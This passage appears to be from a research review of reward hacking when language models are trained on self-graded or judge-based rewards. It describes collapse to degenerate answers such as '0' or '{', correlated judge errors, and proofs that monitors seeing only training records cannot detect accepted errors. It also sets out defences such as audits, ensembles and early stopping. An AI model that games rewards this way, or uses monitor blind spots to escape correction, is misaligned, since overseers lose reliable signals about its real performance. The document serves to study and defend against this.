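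Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after around 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the policy's reward for self-consistency jumped because it had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on MATH, an easier set, led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

The reward depends only on agreement, so a policy that answers "0" to everything earns 1 every time, the same as a policy that solves every problem. Rewarding the policy's confidence, measured by the log-probability of its answer, has the same flaw. The maximum log-probability is zero, and a policy can reach it by always writing the same answer with certainty.

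It is less obvious how useful training leads to "0", because an answer is rewarded only if it wins a vote. On a hard problem, 32 answers may be so scattered that five votes are enough to win. A default answer that the policy gives 15% of the time can win there, though it would lose on an easy problem where 24 answers agree. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, each win also makes the default more common on other problems, and it then wins the vote on more of them. In Li, Pandey and Chen's toy experiments, the checker accepted a wrong answer on a fixed set of prompts, which limited how far the error could spread. With self-grading, the set of prompts that reward the answer grows as the answer becomes more common.

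This explanation fits a result from Shafayat and colleagues, who trained a policy on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Training remained stable for three passes through the data, and the policy performed about as well as one trained with correct answers on the full set. They could choose the easy problems without knowing any solutions, by measuring how strongly the untrained policy's answers agreed.

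Later studies found the same kind of failure in other models. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the performance of three Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, fell sharply when they were trained on MATH with majority votes as the reward. Training stayed stable with the paper's own method, which also uses rephrased versions of each question. In principle, a model that gives every question the same answer would also give that answer to the rephrased versions, so the method probably makes collapse harder but not impossible.

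*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 training steps on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's working contained the correct results, 68.4 g and $\tau_0/k$, but the model gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and received full reward. Evidently, the model could still solve these problems, and training had only taught it to submit a different answer.

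Shafayat and colleagues also found two simple ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on the other test sets.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** The untrained model voted once on every problem, and the program stored the results as labels. Training stayed stable and did about as well as with fresh votes, because "0" no longer earned anything unless it was the stored label.

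Stored labels can still be wrong, and training will reinforce those errors. The gains before a collapse may also be smaller than they look. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that it is still unclear when this kind of training works, and that some reported gains may come from test problems the model had already seen. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model in all their runs, so their results can't rule this out.

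### A false note with two readers

An agent's memory can preserve a mistake long after its cause has gone. Suppose a tool fails during 2% of episodes and leaves a false note, such as "the door is open". If the system has a 5% chance of correcting the note in each later episode, the long-run share of episodes with a false note is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.05}\approx 29\%$$

Without the memory, the failure would affect only 2% of episodes.

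The effect on training depends on which components use the note. If only the policy uses it, the agent's failure at the closed door correctly earns no reward. But a judge may use the same notes to interpret the log. With the door recorded as open and a forward move logged at the doorway, the judge concludes that the agent went through, and the failed attempt earns reward. A planner that uses the note will also keep omitting the key from its plans, so the agent makes more of these failed attempts.

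Shahnazari and colleagues call this tool-memory contamination. They recommend recording the source of every note, checking notes regularly against fresh observations, and freezing the memory when tools become unreliable. Their review describes the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs or how much it harms a policy.

In DreamGym, memory helped overall. The simulator predicts new states using a store of past episodes, which starts with real episodes and grows as the system adds simulated ones. A false prediction could therefore be stored and used as evidence for later predictions. Even so, removing the store lowered success from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena. The comparison doesn't show how many of the stored episodes were false.

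### Chains of errors

Shahnazari and colleagues argue that the worst failures involve several components at once, and they describe two chains of such failures. One begins when a planner's proposals become slightly less feasible. In DoorKey, for example, it might propose opening the door before fetching the key. Real successes become rarer, so the system relies more on the judge to select worthwhile episodes and on the simulator to supply more of them. The judge accepts some episodes in which the agent tried the locked door and failed. These become examples for the simulator, which generates episodes where the door opens without a key. The reward can stay steady throughout before performance suddenly collapses.

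The other chain begins with a failed tool or an outdated note. The false information enters the memory, the planner bases its subgoals on it, and the judge evaluates the resulting plans incorrectly because it relies on the same memory.

A rough calculation shows why the loop matters in the first chain. Suppose the simulator learns from the previous round's episodes, reproduces any errors in them, and adds a new error to 5% of the sound ones. After ten rounds, the share of episodes with an error is

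$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

If correctly labelled episodes from the real environment make up half of each round, the share never rises above 5%. This is a strong argument for continuing to collect some real experience, but a judge that labels failed attempts as successes would introduce errors through the real episodes too.

The review, which hasn't passed peer review, gives no experimental evidence for either chain. The individual links have better support. Planners do propose infeasible steps, judges do accept failures, and ChatGPT's goblin habit did return through fine-tuning data. But these observations come from separate systems, so they don't show one error passing from a planner to a judge to a simulator.

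Researchers could plant a known error in one component and trace it through the others. Shahnazari and colleagues suggest running each component switched off, giving advice, and in control. This would show, for example, whether a planner is harmful only when the judge is lenient. They also warn that reducing one component's influence may not be enough, because the others can take over its share. If the planner loses authority but the simulator still supplies most of the training data, the false door openings stay in the data.

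### Why agreement can mislead

A natural defence is to require two components to agree. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share of wrong answers that both accept is

$$0.1^2+\rho\cdot 0.1\cdot 0.9$$

For a policy that answers 20% of questions correctly:

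| Correlation between the judges' errors | Wrong answers that both accept | Wrong answers among the rewarded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% |

In the last row, the second judge adds nothing. Training also makes the cases in the upper rows more like the last one, because an error that only one judge accepts earns no reward and tends to disappear, while an error that both accept becomes more common. The judges then agree on a growing share of the policy's remaining mistakes, even if neither judge has changed.

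Components built on the same model are likely to have correlated errors because they learned from the same text and, in many systems, read the same context. Shahnazari and colleagues point out that such errors can add up faster than the extra signals reduce noise. Majority voting is the extreme case because all 32 answers come from one policy, and after a collapse they agree completely and are nearly all wrong. Repeated verdicts from a single judge have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that majority votes did not reliably stop their judges from accepting empty answers.

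DreamGym uses one model to predict the next state, decide whether the agent has succeeded and write new tasks. If the model wrongly predicts that a door opens, it will probably also count walking through that door as progress, so its reward is unlikely to expose the error. Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents in the real environments and found no clear disadvantage for those that had started from the same Llama model as the simulator. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of only three agent models could easily miss a moderate effect.

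For *LOGIGEN*'s main results on τ²-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, as it had during training. An agent that had learned to handle that model's habits could keep some of that advantage in the test. Using a different model as the customer would give a more independent result, and using real customers would be better still.

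## Detecting the failures and limiting the damage

Comparing two components can't reveal a mistake they both make, so a defence needs another source of information. Moya and colleagues prove a strict version of this for a checker that accepts or rejects answers. If the checker's verdicts are the only evidence about correctness, no monitor can reliably tell accepted errors from correct answers, and no correction to training can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the correct answers.

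### Why the training record isn't enough

Suppose a checker runs a few tests on programs, and two programs, X and Y, both pass. In one possible world, X is correct and Y has a bug that the tests miss. In another, X has the bug and Y is correct. Now imagine running the same training procedure in both worlds, with the same random choices:

1. The starting policy is the same, so it writes the same first batch of programs.
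2. The checker accepts X and Y in both worlds, so the rewards are the same.
3. The same rewards lead to the same update, and therefore to the same next batch. This repeats at every step, so the two training runs are identical.
4. A monitor that examines the training record gets the same input in both worlds and gives the same verdict. If it flags only Y, it is right in the first world and wrong in the second.

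The record can include the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, so more detailed logging doesn't help. A monitor that guesses at random will be wrong about Y at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

For the same reason, the monitor cannot detect whether there are any errors at all. In a third scenario, X and Y are both correct and the record is the same as in the other two, so the monitor raises an alarm just as often when there is no error as when there is one.

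The argument also applies to attempts to correct the training. A good correction makes Y less likely without making X less likely in the first world, and must do the reverse in the second, so no single update can be good in both. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, a penalty on the size of the reward gradient qualified as a good correction for less than a quarter of the recorded time. When they swapped the labels "correct" and "error" and evaluated the same run again, the penalty never qualified.

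The proof assumes that the checker stays fixed, that it accepts every correct answer, and that the monitor has no other knowledge of which answers are correct. Allowing the checker to reject some correct answers doesn't help the monitor, because it only adds possible worlds. The last assumption matters most, and it is rarely true in practice. Anyone who sees a policy answer "{" to a maths problem knows that the answer is wrong. Exposure audits, the renaming test for the train puzzles and the agent that reads training logs all use such knowledge. Monitoring can therefore still work, but reward curves and gradients can't provide a guarantee by themselves.

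### Using audits to correct the update

An audit supplies the missing knowledge by checking whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the update itself. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance probability $p$, which ordinary training follows, and let $h$ be the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, $p_H$. Subtracting a multiple of $h$ makes errors less likely, but it can also reduce acceptance of correct answers. They therefore first remove the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

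$$h_\perp=h-\frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,\qquad \dot\theta=g-\lambda h_\perp$$

For a small example, take $g=(2,0)$, $h=(1,1)$ and a correction strength of $\lambda=3$. These are the resulting rates of change:

| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's reward only | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Subtract $\lambda h$ | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Subtract $\lambda h_\perp$ | +4 | −1 | +5 |

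The projected correction in the last row leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged, so the correct answers gain whatever the errors lose. The errors shrink only if the correction is strong enough that $\lambda\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2>g^\top h$, which holds here because the left side is 3 and the right side is 2.

The guarantee assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every error the policy makes. In practice, the program audits a random fraction of the accepted answers and gives each error it finds more weight to make up for the answers it didn't audit. If it audits a quarter of the accepted answers, each error counts four times. The resulting estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off.

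Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit task from their earlier experiment, where the checker compares only the last two digits. Each run had 20 rounds and 320 answers, and the results are averages over five seeds:

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
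| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept nearly all of the benefit and took 72 audits per run instead of about 293. The projection mainly made learning faster. With all accepted answers audited, 85% of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct after five rounds with the projection, compared with 66% without it. By the end, the version without it did at least as well.

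This is strong evidence that audits can rescue a run that would otherwise fail. It doesn't show that changing the gradient is the best way to use them, because the language-model experiment doesn't test the simpler method of setting the reward of each error the audits find to zero and continuing with ordinary GRPO. The task was also unusually favourable, since the audits were always right and, at the start, more than half of the accepted answers were errors. If only 1% of accepted answers were errors, 72 audits would miss all of them about half the time.

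### What a clean audit proves

Audits can also measure the hacked share without changing the training. Suppose someone picks 300 accepted answers at random, checks them carefully and finds no errors. If the true hacked share were $q$, the probability of this result would be $(1-q)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

So we can be 95% confident that the hacked share is below about 1%. The bound rises with the number of errors found:

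| Errors found in 300 audits | 95% upper bound on the hacked share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

The upper bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong is inversely proportional to the number of audits, so showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits that find no errors. A type of error that appears in 0.1% of accepted answers has only a 26% chance of showing up in a sample of 300, but it may be common enough for training to reinforce it.

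The result also applies only to the policy that wrote the answers. An error that makes up 0.5% of accepted answers and doubles every 20 training steps reaches 16% after 100 steps. A team could repeat the audit during training, but each audit adds another chance of getting a bound that is too low. If the team runs 20 audits and wants 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold, a clean audit of 300 answers supports a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

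The average hacked share can also be low while one group of problems has a high share. If hard problems supply a tenth of the accepted answers, 300 audits include about 30 answers to hard problems, and 30 clean audits only show that the hacked share on those problems is below about 10%. Accepted errors are usually more common on hard problems, so it makes sense to audit those problems separately and more heavily.

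Finally, the auditor may miss errors. If the auditor overlooks a random 20% of them, the 1% bound becomes 1.25%. But if the auditor never recognises a certain kind of error, the audit can't show how common that kind is. A language model that audits a judge built on the same model may well have this problem.

### A second judge, or several

Human audits are expensive, so researchers often use a stronger judge whose scores don't affect the reward. This second judge also makes mistakes, but it does catch some failures. The panel of stronger models revealed the fall in rubric quality, and GPT-4o's ratings exposed the policy that had learned to answer with "{".

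*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows how this can distort a comparison. If a held-out judge scores an answer too low, every judge compared with it will seem to have scored that answer too high. The held-out judge's noise therefore looks just like an error that all the other judges share. Two held-out judges can remove this effect only if their mistakes are independent. In the paper, the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, someone could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge they held out.

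An ensemble combines several judges in the reward itself, so a bad answer has to exploit errors in more than one of them to score well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles almost always worked better than a single reward model. With PPO, cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest one, reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles generalised better when their members had different random seeds in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles rewarded several kinds of bad answer, because all their members made similar errors.

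Afrin and Shihab's analysis helps explain this limit. Suppose $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$. Averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In their measurements, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

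Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the shared part of the error either. If an answer's true quality were lower by some amount, and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, none of the scores would change. This is essentially Moya and colleagues' argument, applied to several judges instead of one checker. A team that watches only for disagreement could therefore miss the errors that an ensemble is most likely to reward.

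To measure the benefit, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths questions and let the judges choose the best. Averaging five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one (95% interval: 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also substantially reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a simple average at finding correct answers. The average still found a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, although about 37% had one among the candidates.

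The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings. The test also involved choosing among finished answers, so it doesn't show how well an ensemble works once training starts to favour the errors its judges share.

### Retraining the judge along with the policy

Another idea is to keep updating the judge so that the policy doesn't have a fixed target. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a judge that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. The method relies on a rule-based checker called Math-Verify. On a benchmark of judging tasks, 96% of the answers Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers.

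Each training step has two parts. The policy first learns from the judge's scores using GRPO. Then, for each question, the program picks one of the policy's answers that the checker accepts, and a second language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong result. The checker confirms that it no longer accepts the rewritten answer. With $R$ for the judge's score, the update to the judge minimises

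$$-\log\sigma\left(R(\text{correct answer})-R(\text{rewritten answer})\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The judge therefore learns to score the first answer higher than the second.

The new information is the checker's assessment of the policy's current output, which is unavailable to a judge trained beforehand. Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduces reward hacking and, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, improves average accuracy by 0.54%, a small gain for a method that requires training a second model throughout.

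The design also leaves two gaps. First, the wrong examples come from the second language model, not from the policy. If the policy starts answering "{" because the judge accepts it, that answer won't appear among the wrong examples, so the judge isn't directly trained to reject it. Second, the judge gets no update for a question if the checker accepts none of the policy's answers to it. This will happen most often on hard problems, where accepted errors do the most damage. Adding the policy's own audited errors to the wrong examples might close both gaps.

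Moya and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly cover a judge that changes, but its main point still applies. Retraining helps only to the extent that the new labels are better than the judge's own verdicts. A judge trained on answers it had accepted itself could become more confident in the same mistakes.

### Holding the policy back

Early stopping and KL penalties limit how far the policy can follow a bad reward. A KL penalty adds no information about correctness beyond what the starting policy already contains. Staying close to that policy is useful if it rarely makes errors that get rewarded, but if such errors are already common, the penalty helps preserve them.

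Moya and colleagues calculate how much protection the penalty can guarantee. Suppose training starts at the reference policy with an acceptance probability of $p_0$, and continuously follows the gradient of the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Then the divergence can never exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$, and the probability of accepted errors can change by at most

$$|p_H-p_{H,\text{ref}}|\le\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}$$

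This guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. In the earlier example with three answers, the starting policy is correct 20% of the time and writes an accepted error 5% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the formula guarantees only that accepted errors rise by no more than 87 percentage points. Guaranteeing a rise of no more than 10 points requires a $\beta$ of at least 37.5, but the best policy under that penalty is correct only 20.4% of the time, so a penalty this strong prevents almost all learning.

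A weaker penalty can still help in practice, as it did with the ensembles trained by PPO. It can also fail, as it did for the policy that learned to answer "Thought Process:", or do harm, as in the toy multiplication task. We should probably treat a KL penalty as a way to slow the policy down, which gives us more time to find problems with other checks.

Early stopping needs a signal that the policy has started to get worse. Labelled problems, a held-out judge or the self-internalization gap can provide one, but the training reward can't, because it usually keeps rising. A small set of labelled problems is enough to catch a collapse, but it could easily miss a slow decline. With 200 problems and accuracy near 50%, for example, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than a two-point decline.

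Stopping early also can't make up for what the policy would have learned from a better reward. In Plesner and colleagues' run with the weaker judge, stopping at the peak would have avoided the later decline but left the policy far behind the one trained on real test results.

### Switching components off and setting alarms

These remedies mostly concern judges. For systems that also use planners, simulators or memories, Shahnazari and colleagues propose the test mentioned earlier, which runs each component in disabled, advisory and authoritative modes. A judge, for example, could be off, adjust the weight of each episode, or decide alone which episodes to use. The test would then compare performance and stability across the modes.

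This test separates the quality of a component's output from the control the system gives it. If a planner helps as an adviser but hurts when it is in control, its advice has some value, but the system gives it too much control. If it hurts in both modes, reducing its control probably isn't enough.

Testing combinations is harder. Five components with three modes each have $3^5=243$ combinations. Covering every pair of components while leaving the rest at a normal setting takes 51, and five seeds for each would mean 255 training runs. The test also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the components being tested. Otherwise, a lenient judge's own scores will make its authority look beneficial. In rubric training, where the judge supplies the whole reward, switching it off leaves no reward to train on.

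Shahnazari and colleagues also give numerical warning signs. For a judge, the warning sign is an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.08. To calculate it, we sort the judge's verdicts into groups $b$ by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with how often the judge was right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in a group and $n$ is the total. For a planner, the warning sign is that the controller persistently rejects or repairs more than 20% of the planner's proposals. The review recommends giving the judge less weight or the planner less authority when these warning measures get too high.

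The direction of this advice is reasonable, but the evidence for the exact numbers is poor. The review reports no experiment testing them, and its discussion doesn't explain how it chose them. The works cited beside the calibration threshold are about tree search, reinforcement learning without a verifier, and attacks by one agent on another. The works cited for the planner threshold include SayCan, whose robot didn't learn from the plans it carried out, so its results can't show how many bad proposals a learner can tolerate.

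The calibration threshold can also fail in simple cases. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated except on one empty answer, which makes up 1% of the policy's outputs. The judge is 90% confident that this answer is correct, but it never is. This adds at most 0.009 to the calibration error, far below the threshold. But if the judge accepts the answer 90% of the time, a batch of 256 outputs contains about 2.3 rewarded copies on average, and Lyu and colleagues saw patterns spread from as few as 1.92.

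A judge can fail the same test without harming training. If it scores every correct answer 0.8 and every wrong one 0.2, its calibration error is 0.2, more than twice the threshold. But after GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are the same as with a perfect checker.

The planner threshold has similar problems. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that made nearly a quarter of the goals impossible would have exceeded the threshold, yet performance before the game reward was introduced didn't suffer. A planner that the agent must obey can do real damage well below the threshold, since even a 5% fault rate per step blocks many long plans.
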